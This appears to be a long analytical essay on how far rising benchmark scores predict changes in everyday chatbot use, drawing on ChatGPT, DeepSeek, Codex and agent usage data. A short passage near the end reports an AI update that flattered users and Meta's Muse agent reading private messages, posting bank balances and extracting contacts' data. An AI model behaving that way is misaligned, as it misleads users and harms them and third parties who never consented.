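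The 40% figure is a poor estimate for a typical release. It comes from cohorts that the researchers chose because they lasted, and it's easier to be active at some point in a month than in a particular week. The lower figures pool millions of accounts, many of which probably belonged to people trying one model after another.

OpenRouter could test the Glass Slipper explanation by splitting a launch cohort into people who had used the previous version and people who hadn't. If the second group stayed just as long, experience with the older model couldn't be the reason people stayed.

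### From developers to ordinary users

Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's language-model tokens. Its users are mostly developers and enthusiasts, who pick a model from a list and usually pay for each request. Chatbot users mostly get the default model, so if a company moves everyone to a new one, the new model's use will rise immediately whether or not anyone prefers it. For consumer products, a forecaster therefore has to look at total use, or at whether people start using the products for different things.

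There is some evidence that people change how they use a model when they switch to a better one. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) used chat logs to follow 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. They had settled into fairly fixed ways of phrasing their requests, but with the new model they began to vary their phrasing again, about as much as beginners do. A new model may give people a reason to try things they had stopped trying. However, these people chose to switch, so they may have been more curious than most.

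### What remained of the DeepSeek surge

The DeepSeek app is the clearest example of a sudden surge in consumer use. The Chinese company launched its R1 model and public chatbot on 20 January 2025. The app had passed a million downloads by 24 January, according to Appfigures' *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT* (2025). a16z's *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* reports that the app drew enough traffic in the last ten days of January to rank second among all AI products for the whole month.

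Benchmark scores alone wouldn't have predicted this. R1 was roughly comparable to OpenAI's o1, which had come out the previous year. But DeepSeek's app was free, while ChatGPT's Plus plan cost $20 a month. Appfigures' *This Is What Users Really Think About DeepSeek, China’s ChatGPT Rival* found that 14% of positive reviews mentioned leaving ChatGPT to save money. The enormous publicity probably mattered too, and nobody can separate its effect from that of the price.

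Six months later, the figures seemed to disagree about how much of the surge was left:

| Measure | First quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average monthly downloads | 81.1 million | 22.6 million | −72% |
| Monthly active users in mainland China | About 187 million | 170 million | −9% |

The download figures come from Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek in China Plummets to 3% Usage Rate* and the active-user figures from tech360.tv (2025), both based on data from the research firm QuestMobile. The 187 million is calculated from the 9% fall. Downloads mostly measure new users, so they were bound to fall once the publicity faded. Active users are better evidence of how many people kept using DeepSeek, and it still had more of them in mainland China than any other chatbot.

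However, more users may have left than the 9% fall suggests, since the roughly 68 million downloads in the second quarter could have replaced many of them. The first quarter also included almost three weeks before the launch, so if its figure is an average, the fall from the peak was larger than 9%. Meanwhile, Chinese users were turning to apps designed for study and office work, and ByteDance's Doubao overtook DeepSeek, according to Tech Edition (2025).

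### Better models without an obvious jump

ChatGPT's usage data are harder to interpret. a16z attributes a rise in ChatGPT's web traffic in September and October 2024 to the release of o1, but students were also returning to school then. The number of people using the mobile app grew by 5–15% a month throughout the year, and one might expect a clearer jump if o1 had drawn in many new people.

ChatGPT's web traffic fell by 5.6% in December 2025, even though OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that month, while Gemini's rose by 28.4% (Fortune, 2026, citing Similarweb data). Google had released Gemini 3 Pro in November, so a better model could explain Gemini's rise. School holidays could explain some of ChatGPT's fall, but they make Gemini's rise harder to explain. ChatGPT's traffic recovered in January, so the December fall alone was not enough evidence of a longer decline.

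People can spend less time using an app after a better model is released. Tiger Brokers' *ChatGPT Mobile App Sees Slowed Growth in Downloads and Daily Active Users* reports that the average time daily users in the United States spent in the ChatGPT app fell by 22.5% between July and mid-October 2025. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August of that year. The article suggests competition and changes in the model's character as possible causes. But a fall in time spent could also mean that the model has improved, because people spend less time in an app when they get the right answer on the first try.

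## Comparing two years of capability gains with two years of everyday use

The gains from many releases add up over two years, so a forecaster can test the whole method on the past. Someone in July 2024 who knew exactly how benchmark scores would rise by September 2026 would still have guessed poorly how the mix of messages to ChatGPT would change.

### Scores and shares over the same period

The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from about 130 in July 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to about 166 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Under the index's formula, that increase corresponds to a rise in a model's expected score from about 4% to 99% on the ARC-AGI puzzles, and from 23% to 84% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

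Models improved fastest on tasks with answers that are easy to check. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes rapid progress on these tasks and a "growing chasm" between them and open-ended ones. Someone who knew in 2024 that mathematics and programming would be among the fastest areas to improve might reasonably have expected both to make up a growing share of what people used chatbots for.

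Rijo went through all 24 files in version 3.0 of OpenAI Signals and found the opposite:

| Share of consumer ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% | −12.7 |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% | +2.0 |
| Programming, mathematics and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% | −8.9 |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% | +6.8 |
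| Everything else | 24.3% | 37.1% | +12.8 |
| Work-related, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% | −19.4 |

Technical help, OpenAI's category for programming, mathematics and data analysis, lost two-thirds of its share. "Everything else" is what the other topics don't cover, mostly looking things up and chatting. The same shifts appear in most of the roughly 150 countries in the data, so one large market can't be responsible for them.

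Rijo reports that OpenAI recalculated the earlier months when it enlarged its monthly sample from 300,000 messages to a million, so both columns follow the same counting rules. But September is busier for tutoring than July, so the two-point rise in practical guidance may be mostly seasonal. The return to school can't explain the fall in technical help, since programming and statistics homework would tend to raise it.

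### How a share can fall while the number of messages grows

The number of messages devoted to a use is

volume of a use = its share × total messages

Technical help fell by two-thirds as a share of messages, from 13.5% in July 2024 to 4.6% in September 2026. People still sent more technical questions in September 2026 if total messages grew to more than about 2.9 times their July 2024 level (13.5 / 4.6). For writing and for work-related messages, total messages had to grow to only 1.6 times that level to keep the volume from falling.

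ChatGPT's total message volume passed 2.9 times its starting level long ago. Chatterji and colleagues found that work-related messages grew 3.4-fold in the year to June 2025 and other messages eightfold. Since 47% of messages were work-related at the start, total messages grew about 5.8-fold (0.47 × 3.4 + 0.53 × 8). Weekly users then increased from 700 million to about 1.2 billion by the end of September 2026. If the average user kept sending as many messages as before, total messages grew about tenfold over the whole period, with the volume of technical help more than tripling and the volume of writing rising about sixfold.

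A forecaster who predicted in 2024 that the number of technical questions would rise was therefore probably right, but one who predicted that their share would rise was wrong. ChatGPT also had several times as many users by 2026, so the average user may well have asked fewer technical questions than in 2024.

### Splitting a change into who asks and what they ask

A topic's share can change because different people are sending the messages, or because the same sorts of people ask for different things. A forecaster can separate the two by dividing users into groups:

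change in share = Σ (Δw × average s) + Σ (average w × Δs)

Here w is the share of all messages that a group sends, and s is the share of that group's messages that are about the topic. Δ is the change between the two dates, and each average is over those dates. The first sum is the effect of changes in who is asking, and the second is the effect of changes in what each group asks.

These invented figures reproduce the fall in technical help:

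| Group | Share of all messages (w) | Technical share of its messages (s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programmers | 15%, then 5% | 70%, then 40% |
| Everyone else | 85%, then 95% | 3.5%, then 2.7% |

The technical share starts at 13.5% and ends at 4.6%, as in OpenAI's data. The change in who is asking accounts for a fall of about 5.2 points (−10 × 0.55 + 10 × 0.031), and the change in what each group asks accounts for another 3.7 points (0.10 × −30 + 0.90 × −0.8). The programmers in this example don't leave. If total messages grew tenfold, programmers sent more than three times as many as before, but everyone else's messages grew faster.

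Real figures on age and first names can set limits on the first effect, the change in who is asking. According to Rijo, adults aged 18 to 24 sent 39.3% of messages in July 2024 and 30.6% in September 2026, a fall of 8.7 points. With only two age groups, the effect equals that fall multiplied by the difference between the groups' technical shares. If younger adults' technical share was 10 points higher than older adults', the change in age mix lowered the overall technical share by about 0.9 points. To explain the whole 8.9-point fall in that share, the difference would have to be 102 points, which is impossible because it cannot exceed 100.

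The share of messages from users with typically feminine first names rose from 42.2% to 51.8%. For this shift to explain the whole fall in technical use, the technical share of messages would have to be 93 percentage points higher among users with other names, which is an implausibly large gap. A ten-point gap would explain about one point of the fall.

However, age and first name are crude substitutes for what people do all day. A 30-year-old nurse and a 30-year-old software engineer could fall into the same group on both measures, yet ask for very different things. The arrival of people who don't program could therefore still have mattered a great deal. Dividing users by occupation would be a better test, but OpenAI's public files don't include that breakdown.

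### New users or changed habits

Another way to test the effect of new users is to compare cohorts, or groups of people who joined ChatGPT at the same time. Chatterji and colleagues found that changes within cohorts accounted for more than two-thirds of the growth in non-work use in the year to mid-2025, and the arrival of new cohorts with different interests accounted for the rest. This suggests that people used ChatGPT more outside work the longer they had it.

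The best study of individual users, however, found that their behavior hardly changed. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Bing Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, from April to September 2024. Across all users, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, while writing text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individuals' messages became only 6–10% more complex, for instance, and changes across the whole population were about three times as large as changes in individuals. Most of the overall shift came from new users who differed from earlier ones.

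These findings can both be true, because a cohort's mix of messages can change even if none of its members starts asking about different things. Suppose a cohort consists of an accountant who sends ten work messages a day and a retired man who sends ten about his garden. If the accountant gives up ChatGPT, the cohort goes from 50% non-work messages to 100%, although the retired man asks the same things as before. Hicke and Tomlinson tracked individuals, so they could distinguish changes in what people ask from changes in who is asking. But their Copilot data cover only six months of 2024, before people had many of the features they use now.

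Use also shifted in different directions on different products. Between June and September 2025, people using M365 Copilot Chat, Microsoft's workplace chatbot, moved away from looking up information and towards drafting and polishing text, according to *AI in the Enterprise* (2026). Among consumers using ChatGPT, writing fell as a share of use. Microsoft's chatbots ran largely on OpenAI's models, so better models alone can't explain these opposite shifts.

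Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied four countries. In India, Nigeria and Pakistan, the split between work and other uses has been stable since mid-2024. In Brazil, it was almost even in early 2023, then moved to about 80% non-work. Perhaps many people in these countries started using ChatGPT for private purposes and the rest of the world later became more like them. But Roy Chowdhury and Garimella counted conversations from a small paid sample, while OpenAI counts messages, so the two trends could differ even if both are right.

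### Programmers who moved to other tools

A programmer who moves from ChatGPT to Codex no longer appears in OpenAI's consumer data. Such moves could make technical help look less popular just as programmers were using AI more.

Out of every 100 messages in July 2024, 13.5 were technical. About 9.3 of those would have to disappear to bring the share down to 4.6% with everything else unchanged, since (13.5 − 9.3) / (100 − 9.3) is about 4.6%. By June 2026, fewer than 1% of active users on individual plans had used Codex in the previous 28 days. If those people accounted for the whole fall, they must once have sent, on average, more than nine times as many messages as the average user, all of them technical. Some programmers surely sent that many, but probably too few to explain the whole fall.

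The timing is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Technical help had already fallen from nearly 12% of messages to about 5% by July 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues, whose counting rules differ slightly from those of Signals. OpenAI had released Codex only that April, in a limited version that ran from the command line. Over the next 14 months, as the use of coding agents grew rapidly, the technical share barely changed.

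Programmers could have left earlier for other companies' tools or for AI built into their code editors. Programming also lost share in M365 Copilot Chat in the summer of 2025. *AI in the Enterprise* suggests that people may have moved to Microsoft's coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, or similar tools, but says this still needs confirmation. Surveying programmers about which tools they had stopped using, and when, would help settle the question.

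### New features

The growth in image use is easier to explain, because it depends on what the product offers, and ChatGPT has become much better at making pictures since 2024. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia messages reached 7.8% of the total after the release of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. In countries including Brazil and Colombia, they made up more than 10%. The release doesn't explain all of the growth, since the share had been rising throughout the year.

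Requests for images also lowered the other shares by adding to the total number of messages. Everything except multimedia fell from 98.0% of messages in July 2024 to 91.2% in September 2026. If people had only added image requests to their existing messages, every other share would have shrunk by about 7%, with technical help falling from 13.5% to 12.6% and writing from 34.1% to 31.7%. That accounts for roughly one of the nine percentage points that technical help lost and two or three of the 13 that writing lost.

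This new capability changed everyday use quickly, but mathematics and coding benchmarks did not measure it. To predict the change in 2024, a forecaster would have had to look at image generators and notice that most ChatGPT users had never visited an art website but had many photographs on their phones.

### Tasks that models already did well enough

People had little reason to change how they used ChatGPT for tasks it already did well in 2024, which probably included many writing requests. If a model could already turn three notes into a polite email to a landlord, gaining 36 points on the index wouldn't make the email noticeably more useful.

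Hicke and Tomlinson found some evidence for this in WildChat, the collection of shared chats, using conversations from before September 2024. They had a language model judge whether each conversation completed the user's main task. The completion rate was at least 70% for every type of task except finding a website, even among people who used the chatbot on only a few days. This evidence is weak, because two people who judged a sample of the conversations agreed only 62% of the time. A task could also count as completed when the answer was wrong, such as an inaccurate description of photosynthesis.

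Better answers can even reduce the number of messages. Suppose a working spreadsheet formula took five messages in 2024, because the first few attempts returned errors, and two in 2026. If the same were true of all technical requests, the number of technical messages would drop by 60% and their share of all messages would fall from 13.5% to 5.9%, even though people asked for as much help as before and got it in fewer messages.

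No published figures show whether this happened in ChatGPT. Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. The average number of messages per conversation rose by about half in Bing Copilot during Hicke and Tomlinson's study but fell slightly in WildChat. OpenAI could check by counting the messages people send per finished technical task.

None of these explanations accounts for the whole fall in technical help. The changes in age and first names probably explain a point or two, and images about one more. The most likely reason for much of the rest is that many people who don't program joined and existing users used ChatGPT more for personal matters. Some programmers also left, though probably not mainly for Codex.

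### Codex, where capability and use rose together

Codex itself offers more support for the forecast that better programming scores would change how people use AI. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which uses OpenAI's records, reports that the number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* puts the total at 5 million, which is less than half a percent of the number who use ChatGPT.

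Use varied enormously between groups:

| Group, June 2026 | Used Codex in the previous 28 days | Codex's share of all output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual plans | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Business and enterprise plans | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Almost everyone | 99.8% |

Few people on individual plans used agents, so a forecaster who counted those people would have concluded that agents hardly mattered, even though agents already produced about a sixth of the text, measured in tokens. But token counts exaggerate how much of people's everyday use has moved to agents, because an agent can write thousands of tokens while working through a single request.

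People also gave Codex bigger jobs. A language model read a sample of requests and estimated how long each task would take an experienced person without AI. The share of individual Codex users who had sent at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. Johnston and colleagues describe the increase since the start of the year as nearly tenfold. For tasks of more than an hour, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

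A model made these estimates, and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) advises readers to treat them as "directional rather than exact". A more serious problem is that someone who sends more requests is more likely to send at least one big one. If one request in a hundred is for an eight-hour task, a person who sends two requests a month has about a 2% chance of sending such a task, and a person who sends 29 has about a 25% chance. More frequent use could produce some of the rise even if the typical request hadn't changed. Also reporting the share of requests that are for tasks over eight hours would separate the effect of more frequent use from the effect of bigger requests.

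The number of users is hard to interpret too, because the product changed along with the models. During the period, OpenAI released a desktop app and opened Codex to the Free and Go plans. Both changes would have attracted users even if the models had stayed the same. The number of non-developers on individual plans grew 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026, but from a very small start.

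Still, better models probably contributed to the growth in Codex use. Few people will hand over a full day's work to an agent that usually gets it wrong, however good the app is. Codex tasks also resemble those in benchmarks such as SWE-bench, since both involve giving a model a software problem and checking whether its solution works. Forecasters should therefore expect scores and use to rise together for this sort of product.

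### Whether people use ChatGPT more the longer they have it

If better models lead to more use, existing ChatGPT users should also have increased their use, and they did, at least for a while. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* points out that messages grew faster than weekly users between June 2024 and June 2025, so the average user was sending more. In OpenAI's newer data, users were sending 50% more messages a day six months after signing up.

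Some of the 50% increase may come from light users dropping out. If five of ten new users send one message a day and the other five send three, the average is two. If the five light users quit and are no longer counted, the average rises to three, a 50% increase, although nobody sends more than before. If they are still counted, as sending zero messages, the average falls to 1.5. OpenAI doesn't say which method it used. Publishing the share of each cohort that was still active would show how much this matters.

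OpenAI attributes the growth within cohorts to better models and to people discovering new uses. If a better model were the cause, people who joined in 2023 and people who joined in 2025 would both start sending more messages in the month it was released. If people were gradually discovering new uses, each cohort would increase its use after about the same number of months, whenever it had joined. A researcher with the cohort data could see which pattern fits better by plotting messages against calendar date and then against account age.

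The growth may also have slowed. Slashdot's *OpenAI's First Study On ChatGPT Usage*, which quotes an Ars Technica report on the 2025 paper, says that long-term users' daily activity had been flat since June 2025, so recent growth came from new sign-ups. But the paper appeared in September, so the flat period was at most three months and fell during the school holidays. According to Epoch AI, ChatGPT's web traffic has been essentially flat since September 2025, but people have been using the mobile apps more intensely. Web traffic doesn't include use by anyone who has switched from the website on a laptop to the app on a phone.

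### What sets the pace

Researchers disagree about why everyday use has often not changed in step with benchmark scores. Some think capability drives use, but with a delay. Others think people and institutions determine how quickly use changes, and that models can already do much more than most people ask of them.

The Codex study has been interpreted both ways. OpenAI wrote in its summary that adoption "grew in tandem with Codex's capabilities". *From Asking to Doing*, published by Wharton Human-AI Research, a centre that one of the study's researchers co-directs, concludes that adoption depends less on the technology than on how well an organisation supports it.

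The strongest evidence for the view that capability gains change how people use AI after a delay comes from OpenAI, where employees could use as much AI as they liked. By January 2026, engineers had moved more than half of their AI use to Codex, while lawyers and recruiters were still close to zero. The legal and recruiting departments reached about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month. Programming was the first thing agents could do well, and other office work followed as the tools improved. On this view, the forecaster from 2024 was right that models' better programming ability would change how people use AI, but wrong to look for the change in a consumer chatbot and to expect it so soon.

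Long delays also have a precedent in the electrification of factories. Johnston and colleagues describe how early factories replaced their central steam engine with a central electric motor and otherwise carried on as before. The larger gains came when owners rearranged the factory floor around many small motors, which took decades. The gains in the first few years were therefore a small fraction of what electricity eventually provided.

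Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider AI transformative, but argue that its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor argue this at greater length in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they compare AI to electricity and the internet.

The best evidence for Johnston and colleagues' position is that people with access to the same models use them so differently. They argue that if capability alone determined adoption, the three groups of Codex users would look much more alike. They also cite a field experiment in which workers received an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. The workers saved time, but there was little sign that they took on more tasks or different ones. Hicke and Tomlinson's finding that people rarely change their habits would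 help explain why.

But the groups in the Codex study also have different tasks. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan dinners has no software to repair, so low use of a coding agent on individual plans doesn't prove that anything is holding people back. The improved tools also may not have been the main cause of the rapid change among OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters. That change coincided with an internal campaign to get every department using Codex, which included training sessions.

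If Kapoor and colleagues are right about the "growing chasm", and models have improved much less on open-ended tasks than on checkable ones, then models may have become only modestly better since 2024 at giving advice about a quarrel or a leaking tap. The small change in the share of practical guidance would then be what the capability view predicts, and there would be no delay to explain.

The two views often lead to the same forecast for the next three months, which is that most people will carry on as before. Their forecasts differ more over two years. If capability drives use with a delay, today's best scores indicate what ordinary people will be doing later. If people and institutions set the pace, a forecaster should pay more attention to prices, employers' training and which features appear on screen by default.

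A large employer could test this directly. It could randomly give half of its teams a new model and leave the rest with the old one. Within each half, it could give some teams training and access to the files they need. If the new model raised use as much without training as with it, capability would be the better explanation. If trained teams used the old model more than untrained teams used the new one, a forecaster could predict use better from the training budget than from benchmark scores.

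## Looking for uses that nobody has named yet

Usage data can't show a forecaster a use that nobody has thought of yet. Weighting a model's improvements by usage share doesn't help either, because such a use gets a weight of zero.

### A text box with no stated purpose

Someone who has never seen a calculator can work out most of its uses by looking at the buttons, but a chatbot has only an empty box. People can type anything into it, from a question about tax to a request for a limerick, and the screen doesn't show which requests will work. The company doesn't have a complete list either. Its engineers didn't program the model's abilities one by one, and they discover some of them only after training. People therefore find many uses by happening to try them.

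In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) explain why this is hard for users. They start from design researcher Donald Norman's seven-stage model of using software. The first stage is having a goal, and the second is forming an intention, or deciding what to do about the goal. Designers of ordinary software could mostly take the second stage for granted, since someone who clicks "Bold" has already decided to make the text bold. With a chatbot, typing the intention is almost the only action, so most of the difficulty is in deciding what to ask for.

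The paper divides this difficulty into three gaps. Its example is a person who types "Write a toast for Taylor" and gets something generic, because the prompt doesn't mention that Taylor is a best friend who is retiring and plays golf. The instruction gap is not knowing how to explain what you want. The capability gap is not knowing which tasks the model can do. The same person may not realise that the chatbot could first prompt them for stories about Taylor. The intentionality gap is not knowing what to expect. Someone who gets a dull toast can't tell whether the model is bad at toasts or the request was poor, and may give up on a use that would have worked.

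Subramonyam and colleagues built this account from research in cognitive science and didn't measure how often people fail to think of a use. But it would help explain why individual Bing Copilot users hardly changed their habits over six months. It also suggests that better models won't close all three gaps. A model can narrow the instruction gap by requesting details about Taylor before writing. But the capability gap could widen with each release, because the model gains abilities that most users never hear about. For example, someone whose chatbot misread a photographed receipt in 2023 has little reason to try again.

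### What OpenAI expected from ChatGPT

ChatGPT is the best-known example of a use that its makers underestimated. OpenAI released GPT-3, an earlier language model, to developers through its API in June 2020, and by the following March they had built more than 300 apps with it, including text adventure games, tools for searching customer feedback and programs that wrote advertising copy. Sam Altman has since recalled that copywriting was about the only business that really worked. He has also said that OpenAI noticed people talking to the model for long stretches in the Playground, a web page where developers could test requests, although the model wasn't very good at conversation.

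Conversation would have looked like a minor use to anyone who counted requests. In 2022 OpenAI's researchers published a breakdown of what people had sent to an early instruction-following version of GPT-3, mostly through the Playground:

| Type of request | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Generating text | 45.6% |
| Open questions | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Everything else | 22.4% |

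The table covered only people who had signed up for a developer service, so it couldn't show what anyone else would want. Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT* reports that when a small group tested the chatbot early on, some of them didn't know what to talk to it about. Either a lack of demand or the capability gap could explain this.

The team debated whether to limit the product to helping with meetings, writing or coding. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led the work, argued for keeping it broad. Some colleagues wanted to wait for GPT-4, which was already in development. The team also had a warning in Galactica, a model for scientific text that Meta had just withdrawn after it generated false research.

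The technology behind ChatGPT had changed less than the public response suggests. Schulman explains in an interview, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Patel, 2024), that OpenAI already had instruction-following models, which it had made because its original models needed careful prompting. For ChatGPT, OpenAI took a model from the newer GPT-3.5 series and added example conversations to the training. Users could now correct a misunderstanding in the next message instead of rewriting the whole request.

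According to the team that built it, ChatGPT scored about the same on standard benchmarks as the models developers could already use, so a forecaster who had compared the scores would have expected nothing special.

OpenAI didn't expect much either. It released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview", saying the aim was "to get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses". Liam Fedus, who worked on it, said later: "We didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance." According to a press report quoted by Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced that ChatGPT had reached a million users within five days.

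ChatGPT's makers later gave several reasons for its success, such as the ease of conversation and the screenshots people shared on Twitter. It was also free and needed no technical knowledge. These factors were all present at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment work, said the team didn't know why it had spread so fast. We also hear about this launch because it succeeded, and rarely hear from teams that kept their product broad and got no users.

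### Plugins, the GPT Store and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI has also overestimated demand for a use. In March 2023 it announced plugins, which connected ChatGPT to services such as Expedia and Instacart so that people could look for flights or fill a shopping basket from a chat. Two months later Altman met a group of developers in London. One of them, Raza Habib, wrote in his notes that Altman thought most plugins, except web browsing, hadn't found a market yet. Altman suggested that many companies thought they wanted their apps inside ChatGPT but really wanted ChatGPT inside their apps. OpenAI shut plugins down in April 2024.

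By then it had a replacement. People could make their own "GPTs", which are versions of ChatGPT with custom instructions and files, and share them in a store that opened in January 2024. OpenAI announced that users had already made more than 3 million, a total that includes GPTs their makers never used again. The store never became a large part of how the public used ChatGPT, but custom GPTs did better at work. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that about a fifth of its enterprise customers' messages went through a custom GPT or a "project", a folder of related chats and files. Custom GPTs may have done better there because one employee can work out a use and set it up for the whole department, so the others don't have to think of it themselves.

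ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, is the most useful case for a forecaster because it had excellent scores. It could operate a web browser and edit files on a virtual computer, and it set a record of 68.9% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. According to press accounts of OpenAI's internal figures, about 4 million paying subscribers, or roughly one in nine, used it each week at first, but within months fewer than a million did. The same accounts say people weren't sure what the agent was for. It was also slow, and most subscribers got only 40 requests a month, so the drop doesn't prove that people had no use for an agent.

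Before starting a job, people had to recognise that it suited a plugin, a GPT or the agent. By contrast, OpenAI built web search into ordinary chats, where the model can search even when the user hasn't thought of it. This may be part of why browsing outlasted the other plugins, though people also needed it more.

The idea behind a failed product can also return in later ones. Newer agents are advertised for using websites and handling files, two of the main things ChatGPT agent was meant to do. Its decline was good evidence about that version in 2025, but much weaker evidence about whether people would ever give such jobs to an AI.

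### The image craze of spring 2025

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a much better image generator. The announcement emphasised practical pictures such as diagrams and menus with legible text, although staff also turned a selfie into a frame of anime during the launch video. Within about a day, social media was full of family photographs and pets redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. On 31 March Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that ChatGPT had gained a million users in an hour. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said that more than 130 million people had made over 700 million images in the first week. That is about five images each, from roughly a quarter of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

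OpenAI had not prepared for this much demand and had to limit image requests for a while. Prisma, an app that turned photos into paintings, had set off a similar craze in 2016, and so had Lensa's AI portraits at the end of 2022. Both crazes faded quickly, so a forecaster relying on them would have predicted a big spike in demand and then very little.

The spike only partly faded. Chatterji and colleagues found that images and other media rose from 2% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to just over 7% a year later, after peaking that spring. Many people had presumably come to make a cartoon and then found that ChatGPT could also design a birthday invitation. A test of whether a picture matches its description would have shown that the image generator had improved, but not how many people wanted to see their dog as a cartoon.

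Telephone companies similarly misjudged how people would use their product. *America Calling* (1992), by the sociologist Claude Fischer, describes how American companies promoted the telephone for business and for running a household, and discouraged social calls until the 1920s. In 1909 a telephone manager in Seattle listened to a sample of residential calls and classed 30% of them as "purely idle gossip", which he hoped to reduce. His method was much like that of today's classifiers, and it picked up what would become the telephone's main use, but he saw those calls as waste. The comparison is imperfect. Many customers paid a flat fee, so long chats tied up lines without bringing in money, which gave the companies a reason to dislike them apart from any lack of imagination. Everyone also understood what a telephone did, even though the sellers were wrong about which conversations people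 would want to have. Chatbot users often don't know what a chatbot can do, and its abilities change every few months.

### How product teams search for new uses

Product teams can't ask people about a use that nobody has thought of, so they mostly release something early and watch. OpenAI launched Dots, its personal agents, for its most expensive individual plan in September 2026. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) asked Altman why so few people were getting it. He answered that it needed a lot of computing power, and that a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use it. In 2025, Nick Turley, who was then running ChatGPT, similarly said that a team can't know what to polish until after it has shipped the product.

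The second method is to look for workarounds, where people put up with an unsuitable tool because they badly want the result. The people chatting in OpenAI's Playground were an early example. Anthropic found another in Claude Code, a programming agent that originally ran in a terminal, a text-only window that most people never open. Boris Cherny, who created it, has described people using it to plan holidays, recover wedding photos from a damaged hard drive and monitor a tomato plant. He calls this "latent demand". Anthropic responded in January 2026 with Cowork, a version for people who don't program. A workaround is better evidence than an interview answer because it takes effort, but people willing to use a terminal for everyday tasks are not a typical sample.

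Workarounds are hard to find in ordinary usage reports. Suppose a new use had made up 0.01% of ChatGPT messages in July 2025. That would have been 1.8 million messages a week, but a random sample of a million would contain only about 100 of them. OpenAI does not publish counts that small, and the classifier would have sorted the messages under an existing label anyway. Software that groups similar conversations without preset labels, like the kind Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used, is more likely to find such a use. An analyst could run it every month, look for small but growing groups, and check whether the same people come back to that use.

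Teams also interview their heaviest users. The idea goes back to the economist Eric von Hippel, who argued in the 1980s that some "lead users" have needs that most of the market will have only months or years later, and often build their own solutions. In the best-known test, at the manufacturer 3M, projects that started from lead users' ideas had average forecast sales of $146 million in their fifth year, compared with $18 million for ordinary projects. 3M's own staff made the forecasts and knew which method each project had used, so the real difference may have been smaller.

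With chatbots, it is hard to tell a lead user from someone who is merely unusual. A woman who has an agent compare care homes for her father may be doing what millions will do in three years, while a man who has one rename 40,000 photographs of trains probably isn't. It helps to check whether unrelated people have arrived at the same use on their own, and whether they paid someone to do the task or did it by hand before AI. Many families, for example, already spend weekends comparing care homes.

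### The public as the test group

One objection to early release is that it makes the public test subjects without their agreement. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 reached ordinary users before OpenAI understood how much it flattered them. Agents increase the risk because they can act as well as talk. In *‘An extreme privacy violation’*, Constantin (2026) reports internal posts in which Meta employees describe the company's Muse agent reading messages from Signal, a private messaging app, and posting bank balances. Meta calls these isolated incidents, and nobody outside the company has the figures to check that.

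Some of the people affected by a new agent never chose to use it. *Meta's Muse AI collects private user data* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites reporting by Wired that security researchers found Muse extracted information about its users' personal contacts. A user who accepts the risk of trying the agent cannot accept it on behalf of a sister whose phone number and messages are on the same phone.

Laboratory tests miss things, as the Oxford medical trial showed, and early release is defended on those grounds. But this is a reason to test with real people, which companies could do more of before a general release. The Oxford researchers used paid volunteers who had agreed to take part and were describing invented illnesses. Similar tests would catch many accidents but probably still miss some new uses, because volunteers given a task don't go looking for other uses. A staged release like that of Dots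 is a compromise that limits how many people an error can reach but doesn't protect anyone who merely appears in a user's inbox.

### Muse and Dots in autumn 2026

The personal agents of autumn 2026 are the largest current attempt to find new everyday uses. OpenAI and Meta both describe their agents in very general terms. *Introducing dots* calls OpenAI's "always-on agents built to handle everything", which gives users no more guidance than an empty text box. But the agents are also supposed to come up with some of the uses themselves. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises an agent that "suggests ideas", and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an agent that notices a television's price has fallen by $300 since its owner bought it, checks the shop's price-match policy and asks for approval to request a refund. Few people would think of asking a chatbot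 to watch for that. Such suggestions would narrow the capability gap if they work, but people will switch them off if most are unwelcome.

Meta launched Muse in the United States and Canada on 8 September and has published more about its use:

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over 3 million | About 1 October | People who gave Muse at least one prompt in a week |
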